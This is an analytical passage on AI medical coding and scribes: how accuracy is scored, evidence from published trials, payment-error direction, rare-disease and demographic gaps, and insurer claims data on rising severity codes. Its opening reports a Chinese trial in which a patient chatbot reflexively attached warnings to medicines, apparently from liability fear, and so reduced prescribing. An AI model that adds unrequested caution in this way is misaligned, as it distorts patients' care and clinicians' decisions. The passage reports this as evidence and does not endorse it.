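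A field experiment in China gives better evidence that a tendency in software can change medical practice without doctors intending it. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients a chatbot before their appointments, in a trial of more than 10,000 outpatient visits. The chatbot nearly always attached warnings when it mentioned medicines, and nearly always recommended diagnostic tests without reservation. Patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, from a base of 87 percent, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a base of 23 percent, though only 17 percent of them used it. Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's caution to developers' fear of lawsuits, but this is an inference because they did not vary its design. The experiment did not involve billing codes, but it does show that a tendency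 in software can influence the decisions of trained professionals who are free to ignore it, as coders and clinicians are when they review suggested codes.

Trilliant's narrower claim, that a rise in high-level codes is not necessarily fraud, holds up well. So does its point that overcoding by software should be easier to investigate than older kinds of overcoding, because an AI scribe creates a record of the visit that an auditor can compare with the bill. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky recommend random audits of this kind, in which a reviewer compares the audio with the signed note. These audits are possible only if the vendor or hospital has kept the audio.

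## How accurate machine coding is

In published tests, coding software has scored from almost 0 to above 0.9 out of 1. Some of that range reflects real differences between systems, but much of it comes from how the testers calculated the scores and who supplied the reference answers.

### Scoring a set of codes

Most notes need several codes, so software can go wrong by adding a code or by leaving one out. Precision is the share of the software's codes that are right. Recall is the share of the right codes that the software found. F1 combines the two:

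F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays near the lower of precision and recall, so a program can't score well by listing every possible code or only the most likely one. The table shows invented results for two notes, scored against an expert's codes.

| | Birth with haemorrhage | Uneventful birth |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's codes | O72.1, O99.02, D62, Z37.0 | O80, Z37.0 |
| Software's codes | O72.2, D62, Z37.0 | O80, Z37.0, D62 |
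| Correct / added / missed | 2 / 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 / 0 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

On the haemorrhage note, the software confused bleeding soon after birth (O72.1) with later bleeding (O72.2) and missed the companion code for anaemia. On the other note, it added acute blood-loss anaemia to a birth without complications. A tester could report this performance in at least five ways:

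- Exact match of the whole set: 0, because neither note has exactly the right codes.
- F1 averaged over the notes: 0.69.
- F1 from pooled counts, called micro-F1: 0.67. Four codes are correct, two added and two missed.
- F1 calculated for each of the six codes and then averaged, called macro-F1: 0.44. The software scores 1 on O80 and Z37.0, 0.67 on D62 and 0 on the other three.
- F1 averaged over the notes with credit for the right three-character category: 0.83, because O72.2 and O72.1 both belong to O72.

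Micro-F1 mostly reflects performance on common codes, while macro-F1 weights every code equally. The choice matters because a few codes account for most uses. In *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Ortega, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026) trained models on 79,048 Spanish diagnostic descriptions that experts had sorted into 85 codes, 29 of which accounted for 80 percent of uses. Their best model reached a micro-F1 of 0.866, but a model could reach that score while doing badly on many of the other 56 codes.

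Plain accuracy over all possible codes is uninformative. ICD-10-CM has about 72,000 billable codes, so a program that proposed no codes for a note that needs five would still be right about more than 99.99 percent of the possible codes. Accuracy in a coding study usually means the share of codes or cases that match the answer key.

None of these scores accounts for payment, either. F1 counts the unsupported D62 and the missing O99.02 as one error each, but the unsupported D62 would add $581 to the price of the uneventful birth, while the missing O99.02 would cost the hospital nothing because D62 already sets the payment tier.

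### From remembering codes to looking them up

*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush et al., 2024) gave four models the descriptions of more than 27,000 codes and asked for the matching codes. GPT-4 did best, getting 34 percent of the ICD-10-CM codes exactly right, and the models often made codes up. The task tested whether the models had memorised a long list of fairly arbitrary strings, which any database can store perfectly. It involved no patients or clinical judgement.

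Once developers let models search the code list, this weakness mostly disappeared for simple tasks. Cook and colleagues cite a system with lookup tools that was almost always right when coding a single diagnostic term. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* shows how much of the gain comes from the search. Its 33 models coded 437 short phrases, taken from real queries in Brazilian Portuguese, using a primary-care classification with about 1,300 categories. Taking the first search result gave an F1 of 0.80, and the best model, choosing from the list of results, reached 0.87. Ten models exceeded 0.85, while the smallest, with one billion parameters, scored below 0.05.

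Even 0.87 somewhat overstates accuracy, because the scoring did not penalise a model for declining to answer when the search had failed to find the right code. A phrase such as "high blood pressure" is also much easier to code than a note that mentions it, among four other conditions, as something the patient's father had.

### Whole notes

Yuan and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, built a test from 207 outpatient notes. Two experts coded each note independently, and an arbitrator settled their disagreements. With a one-line prompt, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an exact-match F1 of 0.43. The score rose to 0.54 when a code counted as correct if it matched to within two levels of the ICD hierarchy, because many of the wrong codes were close to the correct ones.

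They then tried three cheap improvements.

1. Better instructions. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0.40 to 0.56 with detailed coding rules and a request to reason step by step. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku fell from 0.42 to 0.27 with the same prompt.
2. Fine-tuning. Training Haiku on only 67 notes raised it from 0.41 to 0.57 when it had to produce each code followed by its description. When Yuan and colleagues trained it to produce codes alone, its score fell to zero.
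3. Verification, in which the model compares each of its codes with neighbouring ones. This helped the untrained Haiku (0.42 to 0.47) but barely changed the fine-tuned one (0.57 to 0.58), and it did nothing for Sonnet.

Verification can find the right code only if that code is on the list of options. When the list was certain to contain it, the best model picked it 82 to 90 percent of the time, depending on how similar the other options were. But the whole system builds its list from the codes it first guessed, so the fine-tuned Haiku would have reached only 0.67 even if it had always chosen the best option. The remaining errors were codes that the model had missed altogether or replaced with a code that was not a neighbour of the right one.

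The models also broke rules that trained coders know. They coded a symptom, such as difficulty walking, alongside the slipped disc that fully explained it. They also coded suspected conditions, although American outpatient rules allow only confirmed ones. In general they listed too many codes, which Yuan and colleagues prefer to listing too few, because a person can delete an extra code more easily than notice a missing one. These models date from 2024 or earlier and have been replaced by much stronger ones, so the absolute scores are probably out of date. The gap between naming a disease correctly and following the coding rules may close more slowly, because general medical knowledge doesn't include those rules.

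Cook and colleagues, at the health-software vendor Veradigm and the data company Snowflake, reported a larger gain. Fine-tuning on synthetic notes raised the exact-match F1 of Meta's Llama 3 model from 0.18 to 0.70 for diagnoses and from 0.19 to 0.74 for procedures. But the test notes were synthetic too, and the same kind of automated process had produced their codes. Cook and colleagues therefore asked clinical experts to accept or reject the codes on 100 of these charts, in three areas: advanced illness, frailty and social circumstances. F1 was 0.44 against the codes that the experts accepted, compared with 0.77 to 0.87 against the automated codes in the same three areas.

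The model still found 86 percent of the accepted codes, but only about a third of its proposals were on the accepted list, so low precision caused the drop. Its true precision may be somewhat higher, because the experts could strike out codes but apparently not add any. A correct code that the automated process had overlooked would therefore count as an error.

In the largest recent test on real hospital records, *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 100,000 discharge summaries from a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, and tested them on 12,582 others. The best model, BioMistral, scored 0.78 across all codes and 0.91 on the 50 most common. Without retraining, its scores fell to 0.62 and 0.75 on summaries from a hospital in Taitung, where doctors write shorter notes with fewer sections. Removing near-duplicate records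 from the training data and including more sections of each summary raised the scores across all codes only slightly, to 0.80 in Kaohsiung and 0.64 in Taitung. An older language model, BERT, did far worse in Taitung, where its precision was 0.14, compared with 0.88 on later Kaohsiung records.

A hospital that buys such software is in the same position as Taitung unless the vendor retrains the software on the hospital's own records. Retraining would probably raise the score, but some of the increase would come from the software learning the hospital's coding habits, whether or not they are correct.

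### How often human coders are right

A systematic review of coding in British hospitals by Burns and colleagues (2012) found a median accuracy of 83 percent, with the middle half of results between 67 and 92 percent. Accuracy for the main diagnosis rose from about 74 percent to 96 percent after 2002, when England began to pay hospitals by case. Audits of Scottish records have found higher accuracy than the British median. Cook and colleagues cite studies in which coders' accuracy ranged from about 50 percent to nearly 100 percent, with a median near 80 percent.

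In Scandinavia, junior doctors do much of the coding and medical secretaries check it. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) cites a Swedish government finding that 22 percent of main diagnoses in hospital cancer care were wrong. Norway's auditor general found that up to 40 percent of those for lung diseases were wrong, although only in a selection of records from 2017.

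Human coders also differ widely in accuracy. In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, a Taiwanese study from 2021, eight coders working without software had F1 scores ranging from 0.65 to 0.98.

Disagreement between coders limits the score that software can get. If two coders each get 83 percent of codes right and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on about 69 percent of codes (0.83 × 0.83), plus the few where they happen to make the same mistake. A flawless program marked against one of them would score 83 percent. A score of 0.78 against a single hospital's codes could therefore come from a program about as good as the coders, or from a worse one that has learned to reproduce their mistakes.

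### When the answer key is a bill

Most large tests use codes that a hospital assigned for billing, because having experts recode thousands of charts costs too much. Those codes leave out real conditions that nobody had a reason to record, and they include some that the chart doesn't support.

Suppose 100 notes clearly document acute blood-loss anaemia, and the hospital's coders assigned D62 to 80 of them and overlooked it on 20. Software that correctly assigns D62 to all 100 has a precision of only 80 percent when scored against the hospital's codes, while software that overlooks the same 20 gets a perfect score. This scoring therefore rewards programs for repeating the hospital's omissions and its unsupported codes.

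When the software's code differs from the one on record, an expert can judge which is right. *ChatGPT-5 May Speed Up Radiology ICD-10 Coding*, a trade-press summary of tests on radiology reports, describes such a review. ChatGPT-5 agreed only moderately with the exact codes in a large database, and more closely at broader levels of the ICD hierarchy. When reviewers compared the mismatched codes without knowing which came from the model, they often judged the model's choice the better fit. Such a review can still overstate the software's accuracy, because it leaves out the codes on which the model and the database agree, some of which will be wrong. A fairer review would include a random sample of those codes.

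In Cook and colleagues' test, by contrast, the automated answer key inflated the model's score, which fell by almost half when experts corrected the key. So a flawed key can raise or lower a score, depending on whether the model and the key have the same source.

### Coders working with software

Since a person usually makes the final decision, the accuracy of coder and software together matters more than the software's own score. In the 2021 Taiwanese study, the coders' median F1 rose from 0.83 without software to 0.92 with it, while the median time per case hardly changed. The weakest coder improved the most, from 0.65 to 0.89, and the best coder got slightly worse, from 0.98 to 0.95. All eight coders used the software in the second part of the study, so practice may account for some of the gain.

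Chomutare and colleagues ran a randomised crossover trial of Easy-ICD, a tool they had developed in Norway that suggests five to seven codes for a note. Each participant coded ten long Swedish discharge summaries and then ten short ones, all from a gastrointestinal department. Participants used the tool for either the long or the short notes, assigned at random. Seventeen people enrolled and 15 finished, producing 300 coded notes.

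| | Without Easy-ICD | With Easy-ICD |
|---|---|---|
| Long notes: accuracy | 62% | 67% |
| Long notes: median time | 270 seconds | 122 seconds |
| Short notes: accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Short notes: median time | 102 seconds | 119 seconds |

The only clear result was the time saved on long notes. Neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant, and for long notes the confidence interval ran from an 11-point loss to a 20-point gain. The trial's plan, *Improving Quality of ICD-10* (Chomutare, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2024), set a target of up to 30 participants. Recruitment was slow, partly because some coders feared that AI would take their jobs, and it stopped when the money ran out, leaving too few participants to show whether the tool makes coding more accurate. The answer key depended mainly on one senior coder, although the plan had called for two. Without the tool, the volunteers,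 11 of whom had more than five years' experience, matched this key on only about six notes in ten.

The trial in Kaohsiung was larger but focused on speed. For 13 weeks in late 2024, ten certified coders rotated each week, in random order, between manual coding and three AI models. Across 10,688 summaries, coding was faster with every model than by hand. Dai and colleagues say that accuracy held up, but their evidence for this is weaker. The software scored 0.78 against the codes that the coders assigned during the trial, but by December the coders were using AI for 91 percent of their summaries, so many of those codes came from people who had already seen the software's suggestions.

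### The Wisconsin pilot and trial

An ambient scribe can change coding accuracy without assigning any codes. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at the University of Wisconsin's hospitals and clinics from June to October 2024. Twenty clinicians used a scribe from the company Abridge, which drafted their notes inside the Epic electronic record. The clinicians still entered the diagnosis codes themselves, often while ordering a test or a medicine. Professional coders then checked whether the notes supported the codes for 797 visits by 17 of the clinicians.

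Before the scribe arrived, the standard note template automatically listed every diagnosis the clinician had entered during the visit, as a reminder to write something in support of each one. The designers of the new template left the list out, to keep the note simple and to make use of the assessment and plan that the scribe wrote. Diagnosis accuracy fell from 79 percent (95 percent confidence interval 72 to 86) to 35 percent (28 to 42). The reviewers found three sorts of mismatch:

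- The note described a diagnosis that the clinician had not entered as a code.
- The clinician had entered a code that the note did not support, which an insurer could reject.
- The code and the note differed in detail, so that a vaguer code replaced a more specific one. This can lower a patient's risk score.

The hospital restored the list as a block of text that updates automatically, and retrained its users. Accuracy returned to 80 percent (76 to 84).

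The drop came from removing a template feature that had linked the codes to the text. The scribe had not misheard anyone, and the clinicians were probably choosing codes as they had before. The later recovery may have happened because the list reminded clinicians to document each condition, in which case the notes did improve. But a note that automatically repeats the diagnosis list will also match that list better, even if the clinician writes nothing more. The figures don show how much each effect contributed, and the same doubt applies to the 79 percent measured before the scribe was introduced.

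The hospital's automatic monitoring did not catch the template problem. It tracked how often clinicians used the scribe, how long they spent on notes and how much they worked after hours. All three measures worsened in the four weeks around the problem, but by amounts that could have been chance. The coders found the problem by reading notes, and they spent 598 hours on such reviews during the pilot.

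Since nobody could keep that up for a larger group, the hospital built an automatic reviewer with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the ten most common diagnoses, it had a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.66 and a macro-F1 of 0.73 against professional coders. Afshar and colleagues also scored each note on how well its diagnoses were documented, and the reviewer's scores correlated almost perfectly with the coders' (r = 0.97). Because the reviewer ranked notes much as the coders did, it is useful for choosing which notes a person should read, even though it missed about a third of the diagnoses that the coders found.

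The randomised trial that followed the pilot randomly assigned 66 clinicians to start using the scribe in one of three waves over 24 weeks. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of studies of scribes, says the trial included more than 71,000 notes. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a check of 6,110 of these notes, half of them written with the scribe, using professional coders' decisions as the standard. Notes were scored from 0 to 10 on how well they matched the final billing diagnoses. Those written with the scribe averaged 6.87, and those written without it averaged 5.94. The confidence intervals were narrow and far apart.

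This is better evidence than the pilot's, but the comparison was not fully randomised. Each clinician got the scribe at a random time but then chose which visits to use it for, and the typical clinician used it for 71 percent of notes. They may have left it off for visits that are awkward to document, such as those with several people talking. Balancing the sample by clinician and type of note reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The scale also measures agreement between the note and the bill, so a visit would score well if the scribe wrote down a diagnosis the patient did not have and the clinician billed for it.

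### What 95 percent can mean

Accuracy in published tests is lower than the figure of over 95 percent that GAO quoted from a developer, and it is highest on the narrowest tasks.

| Test | Task | Answer key | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 50 commonest codes, same hospital | Hospital's own codes | 0.91 |
| *Medical Codes Selectors* | One code for a short phrase | Experienced coders | 0.87 |
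| Ortega and colleagues | 85 psychiatric codes | Expert panel | 0.87 |
| Dai and colleagues | All codes, same hospital | Hospital's own codes | 0.78 |
| Afshar and colleagues | Ten commonest diagnoses in clinic notes | Professional coders | 0.73 |
| Cook and colleagues | Synthetic notes | Automated codes | 0.70 |
| Dai and colleagues | All codes, another hospital | Hospital's own codes | 0.62 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Outpatient notes | Two experts and an arbitrator | 0.58 |
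| Cook and colleagues | Synthetic notes in three areas | Codes accepted by experts | 0.44 |

A claim of 95 percent accuracy may still be true as the developer defines it, because software that can decline charts may be scored only on the ones it accepts. For example, a program that is right on 80 percent of 1,000 charts might be right on 95 percent of the 600 easiest and about 58 percent of the other 400. If it sends those 400 to human coders, the developer can honestly advertise 95 percent. Such software may be very useful to a hospital with many simple emergency visits, but it would decline much of the work at a hospital with mostly complex stays.

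A developer might also count a code as correct whenever the reviewer left it unchanged, so the measured accuracy depends partly on how patiently the reviewer checked. Or it might report accuracy for single codes when the hospital cares about whole bills. If each code has a 95 percent chance of being right and a stay needs ten codes, all ten will be right only about 60 percent of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

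Most of the published tests aren't independent either. Veradigm sells health software, and the teams in Kaohsiung and Norway tested tools they had built. The Wisconsin researchers tested an Abridge product that their hospital had bought. Abridge did not fund the trial, but it is listed among the affiliations on the pilot's paper.

A hospital can test the software on its own charts before buying it. Two coders would code the same sample of recent charts without seeing the software's output, and a third would settle the differences. The hospital would then run the software on every chart in the sample and record which ones it declines to code. Coding 300 charts twice by hand would take 220 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time, at the 22 minutes per record that Dai and colleagues cite.

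## Whether errors lean towards higher payment or against some patients

When a hospital tests coding software on its own charts, it learns how often the codes are wrong, but not whether the errors raise or lower its bills or which patients' records they distort. Two programs with the same F1 score can differ in both respects.

### The direction of a payment error

Signed payment error measures how far the software's codes move the price from what the correct codes would have earned:

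signed payment error = (payment for predicted codes − payment for correct codes) / payment for correct codes

If software wrongly adds D62 to an uncomplicated birth, the payment rises from $4,906 to $5,487, which is 11.8 percent too high. If it misses D62 where the code belongs, the payment is 10.6 percent too low. Only the first CC on a claim changes the tier, so an evaluator has to run the whole claim through the grouper with each set of codes.

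Suppose two programs code the same 100 births. Twenty of the mothers have acute blood-loss anaemia, and none has any other CC or MCC.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| D62 correctly assigned | 16 | 20 |
| D62 wrongly added | 4 | 10 |
| D62 missed | 4 | 0 |
| F1 for D62 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Total payment (correct total: $502,220) | $502,220 | $508,030 |
| Signed payment error | 0 | +1.2% |

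At a hospital with 3,000 such births a year, program B would bring in about $174,000 too much. Program A would not change total payment, but eight of its 100 records are wrong, including four that omit a woman's anaemia. An evaluator should therefore also report the average size of the errors regardless of sign, which is 0.9 percent for A and 1.2 percent for B.

### What Medicare's auditors find

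Every year CMS has reviewers compare a sample of Medicare claims with the medical records behind them. Its *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) covers 37,651 reviewed claims from July 2023 to June 2024. In Part B, which pays for doctors' services, tests and other outpatient care, estimated upcoding was $1.55 billion and estimated underpayment was $0.30 billion, a net excess of about 1.1 percent of spending. For hospital stays paid by DRG, the estimates were $0.44 billion and $0.47 billion, so the errors nearly cancel. The comparison is rough because some underpayments have causes other than undercoding, such as a bill for too few units of a drug.

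The near balance in hospitals between errors that raise payment and errors that lower it is consistent with the evidence of rising coding intensity, because fuller documentation can raise the average DRG weight and still pass an audit.

For office visits by established patients, the reviewers found 120 claims where the note supported a lower level than the one billed and seven where it supported a higher one. This ratio overstates the tendency towards higher payment because the sample included more level 5 visits than level 3 visits, although Medicare pays for far more level 3 visits. Level 5 is the highest level, so those visits can't be billed too low. CMS's national estimates, which correct for the sampling, are about $705 million in overpayments for levels 4 and 5, some of it for missing paperwork, and $65 million in underpayments for level 3.

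Until fiscal 2003, CMS subtracted underpayments from overpayments to calculate its national error rate, but since 2004 it has added the two together. The 2025 total of $28.8 billion includes only $1 billion of underpayment. CMS (2026) stresses that this total is not a measure of fraud, and its tables don't separate claims coded with software's help from other claims.

Some small studies find that clinicians undercode more often than they overcode. In *Impact of Coding Curriculum on Dermatology Resident Billing*, trainee dermatologists undercoded 35 percent of visits and overcoded 8 percent, and a course on coding did not change either figure. *The Fermi problem*, an estimate of lost billing in Florida, cites a 2010 study in which a third of family medicine visits were undercoded. Trainees may be more cautious than experienced doctors, and professional groups have as much reason to look for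 lost revenue as Medicare has to look for overpayments.

### Software measured by direction

The closest evidence on whether AI coding errors raise or lower payment comes from ear and skull-base surgery. Younan, Jiam and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Outperform Human Coders in Neurotology Operative Note Coding*, compared a language model with the central coding team at the University of California, San Francisco, on 124 operation notes. Surgeons decided the correct codes without knowing which ones came from the model. The model coded 86.3 percent of notes correctly and the human coders 49.2 percent. On average, the human coders' codes were worth 5.04 relative value units less than the correct ones, and the model's were worth 0.27 more. The human coders omitted codes or chose incorrect ones, while the model omitted some codes and added superfluous ones.

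The model's near-zero average rests on only about 17 notes with errors, too few to show that it would hold. The surgeons who set the reference codes also belong to a specialty that gains from higher codes, and the human coders did unusually badly. In Leipzig, by contrast, Lehmann and colleagues found professional coders nearly perfect, while the language models' typical error was an unjustified cranioplasty code. Whether software codes higher or lower than human coders may therefore depend on how good those coders are.

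Most evaluations don't report whether errors raise or lower payment. *DRG-LLaMA* (2023), a language model that predicts the DRG from the discharge summary, was published with an analysis of ten errors sorted by cause, such as a wrong CC or a missed clinical concept, but not by effect on payment. Oracle's *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* notes that systematic overcoding creates legal risk and that systematic undercoding loses revenue and understates doctors' work, but it reports only exact matches. The correct payment can also be uncertain, as Oracle's expert disagreed with the professional coder on 65 of 117 visits. Unless evaluators settle such disagreements first, any lean they find towards higher or lower payment will partly reflect whose coding they treated as correct.

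Some tools lean towards higher payment by design, because they look only for missed diagnoses. The system in *How can Deep Learning Retrieve the Write-Missing Additional Diagnosis* (2023) searches Chinese hospital records for diagnoses that doctors forgot to list, and recalculates the DRG if one of them raises the tier. The paper argues that the extra payment is legitimate because the record confirms each diagnosis.

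No published study appears to have measured signed payment error, in DRG dollars, for a commercial coding product in everyday use.

### Why rare diseases drop out of the record

Some errors remove information without changing the payment. For example, a hospital loses no money when a second CC (complication or comorbidity) is missed, but that might have been the only code recording a rare disease.

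According to *Bridging the Version Gap* (2026), about 18,000 of the 26,000 ICD-10 codes in the current MIMIC database appear fewer than ten times. Models that learn from past records do far worse on these rare codes, as *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) found with a small language model trained on MIMIC.

| Times the code appears in the training data | Number of codes | F1 (pooled) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 444 | 0.63 |
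| 101–500 | 887 | 0.42 |
| 51–100 | 760 | 0.29 |
| 11–50 | 2,711 | 0.19 |
| 1–10 | 11,279 | 0.04 |

These figures are for the paper's improved method, which raised the figure in the last row by less than 0.01. Other methods help somewhat more. *CoLa-ICD* (2026), which adds outside medical knowledge, gained about 0.08 on codes seen one to ten times, but its macro-F1 remained low.

A cut-off makes the problem worse even if the model's scores are accurate. Suppose a program gives each of ten patients a score of 0.3 for a rare disease and proposes codes only above 0.45, the cut-off in one recent test. If the scores are accurate, three of the ten have the disease, but the program codes none of them. If all ten score 0.6 for a common disease, it codes all ten although only six have it. Counts of these codes therefore overstate common diseases and miss rare ones, so the population appears to have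 less variety of illness than it does.

Systems that look codes up depend much less on how common a code is, because the official list has one entry for a disease whether it is rare or common. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 150 hospital discharge summaries in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*. PLM-ICD, an older neural network, scored 0.66 on common codes and 0.23 on rare ones (those that occur at most 100 times in the training data). CodeSeeker, a lookup system that runs on a language model, scored 0.61 and 0.56 with Claude Opus 4.6 but 0.44 and 0.34 with GPT-5.2, so the gap also depends on the model.

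CodeSeeker nearly always failed on injuries, with an F1 between 0.01 and 0.03. American rules can require several codes for one injury, such as codes for the fracture, the fall that caused it and the place where it happened. CodeSeeker's fixed sequence of searches rarely found the companion codes. A more flexible system that let the model choose its own searches scored between 0.28 and 0.36, but its searches had not returned most of the codes it missed. Companion codes for cause and place rarely affect payment, so a hospital has little financial reason to notice that they are missing. Their absence would hurt researchers who use them to study falls or road accidents.

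### Scores by age, insurance, sex and ethnicity

Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, trained three models on discharge summaries from the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC and scored them by patient group. The best model's F1 was 0.59 for patients aged 18 to 29 and 0.73 for those aged 70 to 89. It was 0.68 for patients on Medicaid and 0.72 for those on Medicare. The scores for men and women differed by less than 0.01. The scores for all ethnic groups were between 0.69 and 0.71, and the score was as high for Black patients as for white patients.

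Jones and colleagues found that a group's size did not predict its score, though they had expected small groups to do worst. Patients over 90 made up 3 percent of the data and had the highest F1. Groups scored higher when their typical diagnoses were closer to those of all patients. Much of the gap between Medicaid and Medicare patients probably comes from age, since most people on Medicare are old and the models code old patients well.

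These results offer only limited reassurance about sex and ethnicity. They come from one hospital and outdated models. The models were scored against the hospital's own codes, so the scores would not reveal whether its coders overlooked diagnoses more often in one group. F1 also doesn't show whether a group's errors add or remove codes.

Models can also use a patient's age as a shortcut. *A Novel Method to Metigate Demographic and Expert Bias in ICD Coding* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) describes a model that assigned atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat common in old age, based on the patient's age rather than anything in the note. Such a model overcodes the disease in old patients and is likely to miss it in young ones. To correct for this, Zhang and Wang have the model also make a prediction from age and sex alone, then subtract its influence from the final score. This raised overall accuracy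 on MIMIC, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether the errors became more equal between old and young patients.

There is even less evidence for visit levels. Oracle's paper warns that its system could learn to assign different levels to notes that differ in the patient's race or gender, and its designers were building synthetic test cases to check for this. No published study appears to report signed payment error by ethnicity, sex or language for any coding product.

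### Conditions that never reach the note

Coding software can't code an illness that nobody recorded, so patients with fewer visits can look healthier than they are. Suppose a chronic illness has a 40 percent chance of being noted at each visit. The chance that it is recorded at least once in n visits in a year is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 87 percent for a patient with four visits and 40 percent for an equally ill patient who can afford or reach only one. A well-known algorithm for allocating extra care disadvantaged Black patients in a similar way, because it used past spending as a measure of need.

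*Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) cites a pilot study of home care in which about half of the problems that nurses and patients discussed were missing from the electronic record. An ambient scribe could capture some of these problems, or it could miss them too.

HCC Buddy's *Ambient AI scribes omit more than they invent* (2026) summarises a pilot in which physicians reviewed 356 AI-drafted notes and found accidental omissions in 18 percent and invented content in 11.5 percent, but judged almost 95 percent of the notes free of significant errors. In a second study, blinded raters scored notes from 11 AI scribes below human notes on all ten measures of quality, with one of the widest gaps in thoroughness. The human note-takers did not face the time pressure of a real clinic, which raised their scores.

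HCC Buddy argues that a coder can catch an invented diagnosis by looking for supporting evidence, but can't catch an omitted one because nothing on the page points to it. The claim about omissions is sound, but the claim about inventions is optimistic, since a scribe may also write plausible supporting evidence. Neither study counted codes, so the effect on payment is an inference. Its direction also depends on what the scribe's notes are compared with. If a scribe omits one condition in ten, its notes support fewer codes than the conversation would, but more than the notes of a doctor who used to omit three in ten.

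Omissions may also affect some patients more than others. Topaz and colleagues report that speech recognition in home care was less accurate for Black patients than for white patients, and they expect similar problems for people with strong accents or limited English. *Toward Automated Detection of Biased Social Signals* (2024) found similar error rates for white and non-white patients in its clinical recordings, so the racial gap may depend on the software or the setting. Nobody seems to have studied how these transcription errors affect the codes.

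### When only some hospitals have the software

Suppose a scribe raises the chance of recording the chronic illness in the example from 40 to 60 percent at each visit. If every clinic gets the scribe, the chance that the illness is recorded at least once rises by 20 points for the patient with one visit and by 10 for the patient with four. If only the clinic of the patient with four visits buys it, the chances become 40 and 97 percent, and the gap between the patients widens.

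Dai and colleagues expect large health systems to adopt AI scribes fastest, because they have integration teams, documentation staff and capital. Clinics that serve poor patients may lag because of the cost or the fear of breaking billing rules. Payers may respond to higher codes by cutting rates for everyone. Suppose two hospitals treat the same number of equally ill patients. If software raises one hospital's average DRG weight by 4 percent and Medicare cuts the base rate to keep total spending unchanged, that hospital's payments rise by about 2 percent and the other's fall by about 2 percent. Medicare made the same kind of across-the-board correction after the 2008 reform, but here the hospitals that can afford the software would gain.

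Tuning seems to improve accuracy. HCC Buddy's *General-purpose AI coded complex surgery at 5% to 12.5% exact-match* (2026) reports a test on 120 plastic-surgery operations. A tool trained on about 55,000 operation reports got every code right in 86.7 percent of cases, compared with 21.7 to 35.8 percent for untuned general-purpose models. Six of the study's eight authors work for the company that makes the tool.

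However, the software may not be the obstacle for long. AJMC (2025), a managed-care news site, describes a test on emergency diagnoses in which small open models did nearly as well as large commercial ones once they could look codes up. Cheap software could even narrow the differences between hospitals, which are already large. In *Potential loss of revenue due to errors in clinical coding*, a senior coder re-coded 464 records at a Malaysian teaching hospital and found at least one difference in 89 percent of them. The 2021 Taiwanese study found that the weakest coders have the most to gain from help. A small clinic would still struggle to check its software as thoroughly as the Wisconsin hospitals did.

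There is very little direct evidence on uneven adoption. All six large systems that Trilliant Health studied had scribes, and no study appears to compare recorded severity in well-funded and poorly funded hospitals before and after the tools arrived.

If the gap does open, it will distort comparisons between hospitals. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 equally ill patients and 48 die in each. A quality model predicts that 10 percent of patients with a recorded severe condition will die, and 2 percent of the rest. One hospital's software records a severe condition in 400 patients, so the model predicts 52 deaths. The other's records one in 300 patients, so the model predicts 44. The first hospital appears to have 8 percent fewer deaths than predicted and the second 9 percent more.

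## What happened to bills after AI tools arrived

No chart-by-chart study of a commercial coding product is available, so the evidence about revenue comes from bills. Insurers have compared hospital claims from before and after AI tools spread, and university researchers have compared doctors who use AI scribes with doctors who don't. Both groups find that bills went up. They have been much less able to show how much of the increase AI caused, or whether the additional codes are correct.

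### Anaemia after childbirth

In March 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that cover about a third of Americans, published the brief by Wennberg and colleagues. They used private insurance claims for hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025 in DRGs that have severity tiers. The share of stays with a CC or MCC rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent in the tenth of hospitals where severity grew most, and from 51.2 to 55.4 percent in the other hospitals.

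Maternity stays stood out, mainly because of D62, the code for acute blood-loss anaemia. Wennberg and colleagues separated the hospitals where use of D62 had grown by more than 30 percent from the rest, and compared its use with that of blood transfusions, which claims record fairly reliably.

| Share of maternity stays | D62, spring 2022 | D62, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
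|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-growth hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| All hospitals | 6.8% | 9.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues call the transfusion rates flat and conclude that coding had changed, not the women's health. But transfusions rose by half in the high-growth hospitals. A fairer test compares that rise with the one expected if the newly coded women had been as ill as the women given D62 codes at the other hospitals. Those hospitals gave about 14 transfusions for every 100 D62 codes, so an 8.3 percentage point increase in D62 would have raised the transfusion rate by about 1.2 points. It rose by 0.4 points.

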